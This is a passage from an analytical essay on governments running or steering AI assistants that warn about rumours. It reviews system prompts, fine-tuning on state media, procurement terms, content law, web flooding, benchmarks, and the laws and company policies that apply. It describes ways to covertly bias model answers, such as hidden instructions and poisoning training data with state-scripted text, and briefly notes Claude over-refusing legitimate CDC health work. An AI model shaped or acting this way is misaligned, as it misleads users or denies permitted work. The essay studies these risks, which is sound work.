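Malaysian officials made a domestic version of this argument, saying that false stories could inflame racial and religious tension. If a government knew such a story was false and said nothing, it would share some responsibility for any violence that followed.

Critics reply that the same office can treat embarrassing reports as threats. A ruling party benefits when people disbelieve reports of corruption, failed policies or rigged elections, whether or not the reports are true. Even honest officials may trust their own department's account too readily. And once a government has built tools to discredit foreign propaganda, a later government can use them against domestic opponents.

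Government prebunking is easiest to justify as defence when a foreign state is acting in secret and officials have information that nobody else has. It is hardest to justify when a government judges claims about itself, as India's unit would have done and as the health agency does when it vouches for its own vaccine. Many cases involve both a foreign operation and a domestic political interest. The false video about James Talarico in Texas was probably Russian work, but it was also an accusation in a close American election. An official warning would have countered a foreign operation and also helped one candidate, so officials from the other party would have had a reason to delay it.

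### What separated the warnings people accepted

None of these governments measured how its warnings changed trust across the whole public, so this comparison relies on the reactions of allies, courts, journalists and opponents. Being right did not guarantee a good reception. CISA's director was fired even though the agency was right about the vote count, and France did not believe the accurate American and British warnings until the invasion was almost under way.

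Independent confirmation helped when it came early enough. Satellite companies did not have to trust the State Department, and within weeks everyone could see whether Russia had invaded. Georgia's hand count was at least as good a check on the election rumours, but it came after the president had rejected the result, and many of his supporters had a strong reason to do the same. Evidence from outside government seems to persuade people most before they have publicly committed to the opposite view, so there is a case for publishing it with the warning rather than afterwards.

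It also mattered whom the warning hurt. The Ukraine disclosures accused a foreign government, and most of the people they were meant to convince had no stake in defending it. CISA's page and the ratings by the group that the State Department had funded each contradicted one side in a domestic political contest. The backlash over the ratings hurt the whole office that had funded the group, including its work on prebunking games.

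Governments' power over other people's speech was a separate cause of distrust. Indian judges left the government free to publish its own fact-checks but stopped it from attaching penalties to them. Malaysia's chatbot, Aifa, has no such power, but the regulator that runs it also polices online content. Fahmi said at the launch that 25,114 items of fake news had been removed since 2020, according to The Star's *New chatbot Aifa launched to combat fake news* (2025). Users might therefore reasonably hesitate to send Aifa anything critical of the government.

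## How governments can shape what an assistant says

Malaysia's regulator runs its own chatbot, but governments can also influence what chatbots run by others tell the public. A government can write the model's instructions, pay for further training, attach conditions to its purchases, pass content laws, or publish so much text that models learn from it. These methods differ mainly in how many assistants they affect and how easily outsiders can detect them.

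### Instructions and reference documents

The cheapest method is to write the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation, which users don't normally see. The operator can also give the assistant a library of documents to search before answering. The health agency might tell its assistant to answer questions about vaccine safety only from the agency's published summaries. If the agency leaves a report on three unexplained illnesses out of the library, the assistant won't mention the illnesses, even though it reports its sources accurately.

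None of this changes the underlying model. The agency can rewrite the instructions in a minute and restore them just as fast, so a test on one day is weak evidence of what the assistant told users a few days later.

The best-known case involved a company rather than a government. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up South Africa's racial politics in unrelated conversations. As Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *State media control influences large language models*, xAI acknowledged that a change to the software had steered Grok towards the subject. People noticed because the change was clumsy. If an assistant were instructed to warn about one rumour and ignore another, each answer would look normal. Outsiders could check for such an instruction by asking the assistant and its underlying model the same questions every week and comparing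 the answers, but they would have to know which model it was and guess which subjects to ask about.

The prompt itself would be better evidence, but governments may keep it secret. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for US federal agencies, treated system prompts as government data in an early draft of its contract terms, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under that draft, a company that objected to an agency's instructions could not have published them without permission.

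### National versions of a model

A government can also have a developer train an existing model further, which changes the model itself. In May 2025 OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments versions of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens' language and culture. Further training may only teach a health assistant the names of local clinics and medicines, but it can also change how a model describes the government.

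Waight and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text. They trained one copy on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, another on other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

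After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country. The training also shifted answers in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. Most governments have published far more than 6,400 documents, so they have enough material to do the same.

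Anyone who has both versions of a model can detect such a change by comparing their answers. Without the original, testers can compare the model's answers in different languages. An article in the Kyiv Independent describes a test of six AI systems on seven facts about the war in Ukraine, such as who committed the atrocities in Bucha. Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin claims in 86% of its Russian answers but refused to answer 86% of the questions in English.

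That contrast is hard to explain as ordinary error, but its cause is unclear because training, a hidden instruction, a filter or fear of Russian law could each produce it. Samokhodskyi, who set out the method in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, writes that the aim was not to prove intent or infer causes.

### Conditions of purchase

Governments are also large customers. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to the public but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. All its examples of ideology come from the political left. In one, according to the order, a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements.

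The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under its "truth-seeking" principle, a language model must prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under its "ideological neutrality" principle, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued purchasing guidance on the two principles.

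Agencies may ask vendors to disclose a model's system prompts and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. That could expose some of the influence described here, but only to the agency, since the vendor does not have to tell the public. OMB also lets agencies decide whether the principles should apply to models they develop themselves, so an assistant built by the health agency might not have to meet the neutrality standard that would apply to one it bought.

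An honest prebunk would satisfy both principles as written, but the government, as the customer, decides what counts as a breach. GSA's early draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its only example of an ideological dogma. The draft let the government test models against benchmarks it did not have to disclose. It also barred models from refusing a lawful government request because of a company's own policies, so a company that prohibited one-sided political messaging might have had to supply it.

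Technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to several parts of the terms, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). GSA then removed most of the language about unbiased principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. The terms took effect on 19 October 2026. They cover chatbots and assistants and override conflicting company policies, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

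A vendor can meet such terms by adding instructions for its government customers only. It can also retrain the model it sells to everyone, which would extend the government's preferences to people who have nothing to do with the contract. Outsiders can read the published terms and compare a model's answers before and after a deal. But companies update their models for many reasons, so a change in the answers would not prove that the contract caused it.

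### Content law

A law can affect every assistant in a country at once. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their models must not produce content that, among other things, incites people to overthrow the state, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

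A technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical requirements for developers. They must sample each source of training data and discard the source if more than 5% of the sample is unlawful or harmful. They also need a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and two sets of test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first set and no more than 5% of those in the second. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, and a developer cannot comply by having it refuse every sensitive question.

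The law therefore affects a model's training data, its later training and the filters around it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Waight and colleagues recall, its answers made news for closely following the Chinese government's preferences. The law is public, so outsiders know roughly what to look for. If a company also lets people download its model, outsiders can run it themselves and compare its answers with those in the company's app. A refusal that occurs only in the app probably comes from a filter, and one that occurs in both probably comes from training.

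### Text on the open web

Developers train models on web pages collected in bulk, and many assistants also search the web before they answer. A government can therefore influence a foreign company's assistant without contacting the company. Waight and colleagues examined training data in six studies, five of them about China.

| What the researchers did | What they found | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
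| Searched about 190 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, a public training set | 1.64% shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected | State text is in public training data |
| Gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of that news | The models completed 3% to almost 10% of them | Commercial models have probably trained on it |
| Trained Llama 2 further on scripted news | Its answers became more favourable to the government | Cause and effect, in that model |
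| Asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English | People rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75% of the time | An effect of language, whatever the reason for it |
| Repeated the comparison with real users' questions and several models | The same pattern | The same, in more realistic conditions |
| Compared answers about 37 countries in the local language and in English | Local-language answers were more favourable to governments where the press was less free | A correlation |

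The overall share of 1.64% is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The overall share ranged from 3% to 24% among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. The rest had copied the text, so a developer could not remove most of it by blocking official addresses.

The difference between the Chinese and English results could also arise because people writing in Chinese think better of China than people writing in English do. The training experiment partly addresses this, since scripted news changed the model more than other Chinese text did. The comparison of 37 countries is weaker evidence, because countries without a free press also differ from the others in wealth, population and how much their citizens write online. To settle the matter, a developer would have to train a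 large commercial model twice, once with the state text and once without it, and nobody has published such a test.

Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media is the best single explanation for all six results. That seems right, but the size of its effect on the assistants people use now is still unknown. The main studies used old models, although the team found the same patterns when it repeated three of the studies with newer models.

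The researchers think this influence has so far been unintentional, because China's government wrote the articles for Chinese readers. They also found signs of the same process in a harmless setting, the vaccination schedules that health authorities publish in different countries. An honest health agency that posts clear guidance in a language with little other text may be shaping what assistants say in that language.

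Web search gives governments a quicker route, since a page can affect answers as soon as it appears. For *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan in late 2025 and told them to cite their sources. The assistants cited state-aligned outlets in 57% of their answers.

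FDD's experts decided which outlets to count. They included Qatar-funded Al Jazeera, which appeared 52% of the time, but not the BBC. Readers who disagree with including Al Jazeera may prefer a narrower result. Answers to 20% of neutral questions about the war in Ukraine cited the Russian state news agency TASS or Pravda, a network of websites that republishes Russian propaganda.

A citation does not prove that the source changed the answer. FDD found that answers were often more moderate than the articles they linked to. It says assistants cite state outlets mostly because many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI systems, while state outlets are free and publish a great deal.

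The Pravda network is an extreme case. It published about three and a half million articles in 2024, according to the Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT*. It is less certain that publishing at this volume works as intended, since Alyukov and colleagues traced chatbots' use of such sites to a lack of better sources on obscure claims. Influence through linked sources is the easiest kind for users to check because they can see the links. Influence through training is harder to check because the text leaves no link and companies rarely publish their training data.

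### Estonia's test of a good answer

A government can also influence models by grading them. In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government sponsors, published a test of how well models resist Russian propaganda. The institute and Propastop, a volunteer group that counters disinformation, drew up 14 categories of Russian narrative. The categories cover subjects such as Crimea, NATO and the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026).

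The institute asked 60 models 75 questions in Estonian, English and Russian. Some questions were neutral, some assumed that a Russian claim was true, and some tried to make the model produce misinformation. The models could not search the web. The institute calibrated another model, Claude Opus 4.5, against the judgement of Propastop's experts, then used it to score each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant the answer amplified a misleading claim, and a score of 5 meant it was balanced (Desmarais, 2026, *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda*).

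The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Claude models ranked highest and that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also did well. The Claude results need some caution, because a judge from the same family may favour answers that resemble its own. Qwen's result suggests that a model built under Chinese content law can still reject another government's propaganda. All four models from the French company Mistral scored below 40%. France has agreed to use Mistral's technology in its armed forces and public bodies, but buying from a domestic company does not guarantee protection against foreign influence.

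Estonia has good reason to run such a test, and many of the answers it wants are plainly correct, but others require more judgement. Desmarais lists the claim that NATO broke a promise not to expand eastwards among the false narratives. In 1990 the American secretary of state did tell the Soviet leader that NATO would not move east, but no treaty said so, and historians still dispute what the assurance covered. A good answer would explain all of this, but whether it scored a 5 would depend on experts chosen by one side of a conflict.

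Every category in the test concerns a Russian narrative, so a high score does not show that a model would challenge a misleading claim by Estonia or NATO. Developers who want to do well in Estonia still have a reason to train for the test, because it is one of six benchmarks in the institute's public ranking. The institute publishes its data and methods on its website, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, so critics can examine the questions and object to them, which they could not have done with the undisclosed benchmarks in GSA's draft.

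### How true warnings can mislead

All these methods can serve a government's interests even if every prebunk is true, because someone still has to choose which falsehoods to warn about.

A government's assistant can give accurate warnings, backed by evidence, that protect voters from only one side's exaggerations. Suppose hospitals are the main issue in an upcoming election. The opposition says the government has closed 40 hospitals, when it has closed 12. The health minister says waiting times have halved, when they have fallen by a tenth. The health ministry's assistant warns every user about the claim of 40 closures, lists the 12 real ones and links to the records, but it doesn't mention waiting times unless someone asks.

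Now suppose each side spreads ten false claims and users have a 30% chance of believing each one. A prebunk lowers that chance to 20%, and the ministry has time to issue ten prebunks. The table shows how many false claims an average user would believe.

| | Opposition's false claims | Government's false claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Ten warnings about the opposition's claims | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
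| Five warnings about each side's claims | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Both campaigns leave users with one fewer false belief, but after the one-sided campaign, the errors that remain favour the government. A fact-checker who read all ten warnings would find no mistakes in either campaign. Both campaigns could also get the same score in a trial that tested how well users tell true claims from false ones, if it mixed claims from both sides.

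The choice of which falsehoods to warn about can also mislead users. Users who have seen ten warnings about the opposition and none about the government may conclude that the opposition lies more, which would be reasonable if the assistant warned about every falsehood it found. They may then doubt the opposition when it truthfully says that 12 hospitals have closed.

A government could bias which rumours an assistant warns people about by adding a single line to its system prompt, such as a list of rumours to watch for. An office's remit could have the same effect. India's PIB Fact Check, for example, has a remit that keeps it from correcting lies that concern only an opposition party. The bias can be unintentional, because officials hear first about the rumours that damage their own department and already have the documents to refute them.

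However, an unequal count does not prove that a government is biased. During an epidemic, the most dangerous rumours might all come from one political movement, and an agency that insisted on equal numbers would waste warnings on trivial claims from the other side. To judge the ministry's choices, an outsider would need to see which false claims it considered but did not warn about, and its reasons. If the assistant gave different warnings to different users, the outsider would also need to know who received which. Otherwise, a government could issue five warnings about each side's claims but show the warnings about its own side only to people who had already decided to vote for it.

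## Laws and company rules that already apply

Existing laws and company policies would stop some abuses of a government-run assistant, but most were written with other problems in mind. The following invented case can be used to test each rule. Three weeks before a national election, the interior ministry launches a chatbot that warns voters about rumours. The ministry organises the vote, and the minister belongs to the governing party. Four false rumours are spreading. Opposition supporters claim that a warehouse fire destroyed ballots in the south, and that the president's brother-in-law owns the firm that counts the votes. Government supporters claim that thousands of foreigners have registered to vote, and that a judge has removed the opposition leader from the ballot.

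The ministry could run its chatbot in several ways. An open chatbot would name the ministry, cite its records and warn about all four rumours. A disguised chatbot would give the same warnings in the name of an invented voters' charity. A one-sided chatbot would name the ministry and cite accurate records, but warn only about the two rumours that hurt the government.

### The American government may take sides

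The nearest American equivalent to this ministry is the Department of Homeland Security, whose cybersecurity agency ran the "Rumor Control" page in 2020. The First Amendment stops the government from suppressing other people's speech, but under the government speech doctrine it lets the government choose its own message. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a Utah city could keep a Ten Commandments monument in its park and turn down one from a small religious group, because permanent monuments in the park were the city's own speech.

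The doctrine has a practical basis, since no health department could work if it had to balance every warning about smoking with an advertisement for cigarettes. People who dislike the government's message can vote for a different government. That safeguard is weaker against the ministry's chatbot than against a monument, because the chatbot could influence how they vote.

The government speech doctrine might even cover a chatbot that hides the government's role. *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) concerned the "Beef. It's What's for Dinner" advertisements, which cattle producers had to pay for under a federal programme. Many credited "America's Beef Producers", but the Supreme Court treated the advertisements as government speech whether or not the audience realised that the government was behind them.

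### What Congress forbids

Since 1951, Congress's spending laws have barred federal agencies from using public money for "publicity or propaganda" within the United States unless Congress has authorised it. Congress has never defined those words, but its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), applies them to self-praise, purely partisan material and covert propaganda, meaning material an agency produces while concealing its role.

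GAO has found covert propaganda several times. In 2004 it objected to ready-made television reports about a new Medicare law. The health department had paid for the reports, which ended with a narrator signing off like a journalist. In 2015 it objected to a message the Environmental Protection Agency had written to support its own clean water rule. Volunteers who knew the agency had written the message let a website post it from their social media accounts. It reached about 1.8 million people, and the volunteers' followers did not know that it came from the agency.

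The disguised chatbot would break this rule, but the one-sided chatbot probably would not. GAO also examined leaflets and advertisements that the health department had openly issued about the same Medicare law. It found notable omissions but no violation, because the material was not purely partisan. A warning about ballots has an obvious official purpose, so the ministry could make the same defence.

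GAO cannot punish anyone either, and the executive branch does not have to accept its interpretation. In 2005 the Justice Department told agencies that the ban did not cover purely informational material, even if an agency hid its role in producing it. The ministry would describe its warnings as informational.

The Hatch Act of 1939 comes closer to covering the one-sided chatbot. It forbids most federal employees from using their official authority to affect the result of an election. An official who told staff to ignore two rumours because those rumours helped the governing party would break it. But somebody would have to prove that motive, and the official could give innocent reasons, such as having records about the ballots but none about the judge.

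The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 applies only to the State Department's information programmes and foreign-facing broadcasters such as Voice of America. For decades it largely kept their material from American audiences. Americans have been able to obtain this material since 2013, but the agencies still may not spend money to influence American public opinion. The act therefore prohibits a State Department chatbot aimed at American voters, but not one for foreigners that some Americans happen to use. It does not cover the Department of Homeland Security.

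### Pressure on other companies' assistants

The ministry might also want commercial chatbots to repeat its warnings. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to go easier on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the association could sue. Officials may criticise a view and try to persuade companies to shun it, but may not use threats to suppress it. The ministry could therefore send AI companies its list of rumours, but could not hint that it would investigate any company that ignored the list. The judges in Bombay made a similar distinction when they struck down penalties for platforms but let the government keep publishing fact-checks.

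People who suspect such pressure may find it hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over officials' contacts with platforms about posts on COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had gone too far, because the users had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts, or that such removals were likely to happen again.

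Official pressure would be even harder to prove with a chatbot than with a social media platform. A social media user can at least point to a missing post. If a chatbot dismisses someone's true report, that person may never find out. Even if they did, they would have to show that the dismissal came from official pressure and not from the model's training, its instructions or a poor web search.

### The European Union's AI Act

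Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban covers governments as well as companies, but it applies only if a system meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour, or does so in effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
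- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The disguised chatbot is deceptive, but its warnings are true, so it is debatable whether it impairs anyone's decision. The requirement of harm also makes the ban harder to apply, because the Act's introductory text gives physical health, psychological health and financial interests as the main examples, and a changed vote fits none of them neatly. The one-sided chatbot is almost certainly outside the ban.

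Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. It doesn't require providers to say who runs the chatbot, so the disguised chatbot could satisfy the article by introducing itself as the voters' charity's AI assistant.

Article 50 also requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so an AI-written article that an official had checked could be published without a label.

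The 2026 amendment to the Act left these two duties in place but postponed more relevant ones, those for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act classes a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Such systems will have to keep logs, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy. Even then the ministry might escape these duties, because the classification depends on the intended purpose that the provider describes, and the ministry would say that it intended only to inform.

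An interior ministry might also claim an exemption. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for defence or national security, and Article 50 exempts some systems authorised by law to detect or prevent crime. A ministry that blamed the rumours on a foreign power might claim the national security exemption, but it would find it hard to show that a public chatbot that also tells people where to vote is used exclusively for that purpose. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined for breaking the rules.

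A separate EU regulation has required labels on political advertising since October 2025. It exempts official information unless that information is designed to influence a vote and likely to do so. If someone could prove that the one-sided chatbot met both conditions, the ministry would have to label its warnings as political advertising and continue to name itself as the sponsor.

### Freedom of expression in Europe

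Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the right to hold opinions and to receive and pass on information without interference from public authorities. A law like China's, which dictates what every AI assistant in the country may say, would interfere with this right, and a government would have to show that the law was necessary in a democratic society. A ministry that only expresses its own views does not stop anyone else from speaking or listening.

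Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights can still apply when the state dominates the supply of news. In *Manole and Others v. Moldova* (2009), journalists at the state broadcaster complained of political control. The European Court of Human Rights found that the broadcaster had favoured the president and government when it had little national competition. It held that Moldova had failed in its duty to give the public access to impartial and accurate information and a range of opinions. A state chatbot might create a similar situation if most citizens relied on it for news, but not if it were one source among many. The Court has not decided such a case.

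### What AI companies allow

If the ministry builds its chatbot on a commercial model, it must also accept the supplier's rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid customers to manipulate or deceive people, campaign, lobby, interfere in elections or discourage people from voting. They also require approval for uses that serve national security or law enforcement. The ministry might therefore need OpenAI's permission if it presented its chatbot as a defence against foreign interference. OpenAI can grant exceptions to some of its rules case by case.

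OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as mass messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is "direct or implied". It bans all users, not only official campaigns, from running public-facing campaign chatbots. The open chatbot supports nobody, so it would be allowed. The one-sided chatbot could count as implied advocacy, so this is one of the few rules that might apply to it. But each of its messages would be an accurate statement about ballots or vote counting, so OpenAI could detect the advocacy only by noticing which rumours the chatbot left out.

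OpenAI's standards for its models give less protection than they first seem to. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, the company promises not to allow their use for large-scale manipulation or for eroding participation in civic life. Subject to these fixed rules, a model should follow instructions from OpenAI first, then from the developer who built the application (here, the ministry), and then from the user. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. That reasoning works for shops and banks, but not for an interior ministry, because voters can't switch to another one.

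OpenAI's clearest promise about one-sided information, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), is that it designs ChatGPT not to "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints" in order to nudge people. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits the company not to use its own instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. But these promises concern OpenAI's own product, and a chatbot that the ministry built on the same model would run on the ministry's instructions. OpenAI encourages outside developers to be open about the rules they set but does not require it.

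Anthropic has narrowed its rules on political use. *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes a ban on all political campaigning and lobbying. Since September 2025, the company has prohibited only political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters, according to the summary *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025). The ministry would therefore break the rules if it showed some warnings only to likely opposition voters, but probably not if it showed every voter the same one-sided set.

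Governments may also get different terms. *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic make separate contracts with government customers, and notes that Anthropic alone judges whether their safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's ban on disinformation campaigns still applies in the example it has published, which concerns foreign intelligence analysis, but this does not show what other contracts contain. Similarly, Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution that includes an instruction not to manipulate people, but the constitution covers only the models it offers for general use.

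Google's December 2024 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes if the aim is to deceive. It allows exceptions where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. Accurate warnings from a ministry that identifies itself would not break the policy, no matter how selective they were. It is less clear whether the policy forbids the disguised chatbot, which gives a false source but makes no false claims about the election.

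### How companies define an influence operation

The companies do act against governments that hide their involvement. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes bans on accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese firm working for provincial governments. The firm had mainly targeted Americans, and one of its documents described setting up social media accounts that platforms would not detect.

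The companies focus on concealment when they look for influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics without revealing "the true identity or intentions" of those behind them. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* defines influence operations by their use of fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. In simulated conversations that tested for such operations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94% of the time.

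The disguised chatbot would meet both definitions. The one-sided chatbot would not meet Anthropic's, because it uses no fake persona or fabricated content. Someone could argue that it meets OpenAI's because the ministry hid its intentions by not revealing how it chose the rumours, but that would stretch a definition meant for people who pretend to be somebody else.

### How far a supplier's limits hold

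Even a supplier that objected to the one-sided chatbot might not be able to stop it. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense was over whether a company that sells a model to a government can limit how the government uses it, though the uses at issue were weapons and surveillance rather than persuasion.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of Claude. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon began demanding the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise,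 he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although the department was free to choose another supplier. A week later, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The department had made a separate designation under a broader 2018 law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

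Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both sides of that ruling. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that only what a supplier does to its product matters under the law, so good motives are no defence. Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not go on using old versions for ever.

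Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deceit, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

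Anthropic's limits were also weak in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. A supplier whose model ran inside the interior ministry's systems could be equally unable to see how it was used, and might never learn that the chatbot was not addressing two of the four rumours.

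A supplier has more control when an agency uses its ordinary commercial model. According to the same court order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did this in 2025, and Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The company's safeguards had interfered with what seem to have been legitimate public health tasks, so stricter controls by suppliers would also have drawbacks.

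A supplier can refuse to sell, but that protects voters only if its competitors refuse too. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The US procurement order of 2025 puts more pressure on vendors, because they can lose a contract over answers that an agency considers ideological. The government also has a fair argument, since an elected government answers to voters and courts, and few people would want a company, perhaps a foreign one, to decide which election rumours their government may correct.

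### The gap between hidden and one-sided messages

The table applies each rule to the three chatbots. Several of the entries are judgements about questions that no court or company has settled.

| Rule | Open | Disguised | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government speech doctrine | Permits | Probably permits | Permits |
| US ban on propaganda spending | Permits | Forbids | Permits unless purely partisan |
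| Hatch Act | Permits | Permits unless meant to sway the election | Forbids if meant to sway the election |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Permits | Forbids only if significant harm is likely | Permits |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Must disclose the AI | Must disclose the AI, but not the ministry | Must disclose the AI |
| Human rights convention, Article 10 | Permits | Unclear | Permits unless the state dominates the news |
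| OpenAI's policies | Permit, perhaps with approval | Forbid | May forbid as implied campaigning |
| Anthropic's policies | Permit | Forbid | Probably permit unless it targets particular voters |
| Google's policy | Permits | Unclear | Permits |

Most of these rules cover only concealment or falsehood, and the one-sided chatbot involves neither. One reason to allow such messages is that governments have to choose what to talk about, and a court that judged every choice would end up running the ministry's communications. Another is that every warning would be true, so a ban could leave some voters believing a false rumour that the chatbot would have corrected.

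Some national constitutions are stricter. In 1977 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on advertisements and brochures in which the federal government had praised its own record before the 1976 election. The court held that a government may explain its policies but may not use public money to help or harm a party's chances, and that it must show particular restraint as an election approaches. A German interior ministry that warned voters only about the opposition's rumours would risk breaking this rule even if every warning were accurate.

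Ireland has a similar rule for referendums. The Irish Supreme Court held in 1995 that the government could not spend public money on one side of a referendum campaign. In 2012 the government published a booklet and a website about a proposed amendment on children's rights, and presented them as neutral information. Two days before the vote, the court found that much of the material was not fair or impartial. One passage also misstated the amendment's effect. The vote went ahead, the amendment passed, and a later challenge to the result failed.

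The Irish judges could read the booklet, but a court judging the one-sided chatbot would need records of its private conversations with thousands of people, and of which rumours the ministry had decided to ignore. Journalists and campaign groups might be able to demand those records. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 can give public watchdogs a right to information that the state already holds. That right is of little use if the ministry keeps no records, and enforcing it in court could take years, by which time the election would be long over.

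## Norms for a government-run prebunking assistant

Because the law rarely forbids accurate but one-sided warnings, citizens mostly depend for protection on limits that a government accepts voluntarily. Several public bodies have published guidance on responding to misinformation, but they wrote it for officials who issue press releases and run campaigns, and it barely covers an assistant that warns citizens in private conversations.

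### What existing guidance asks for

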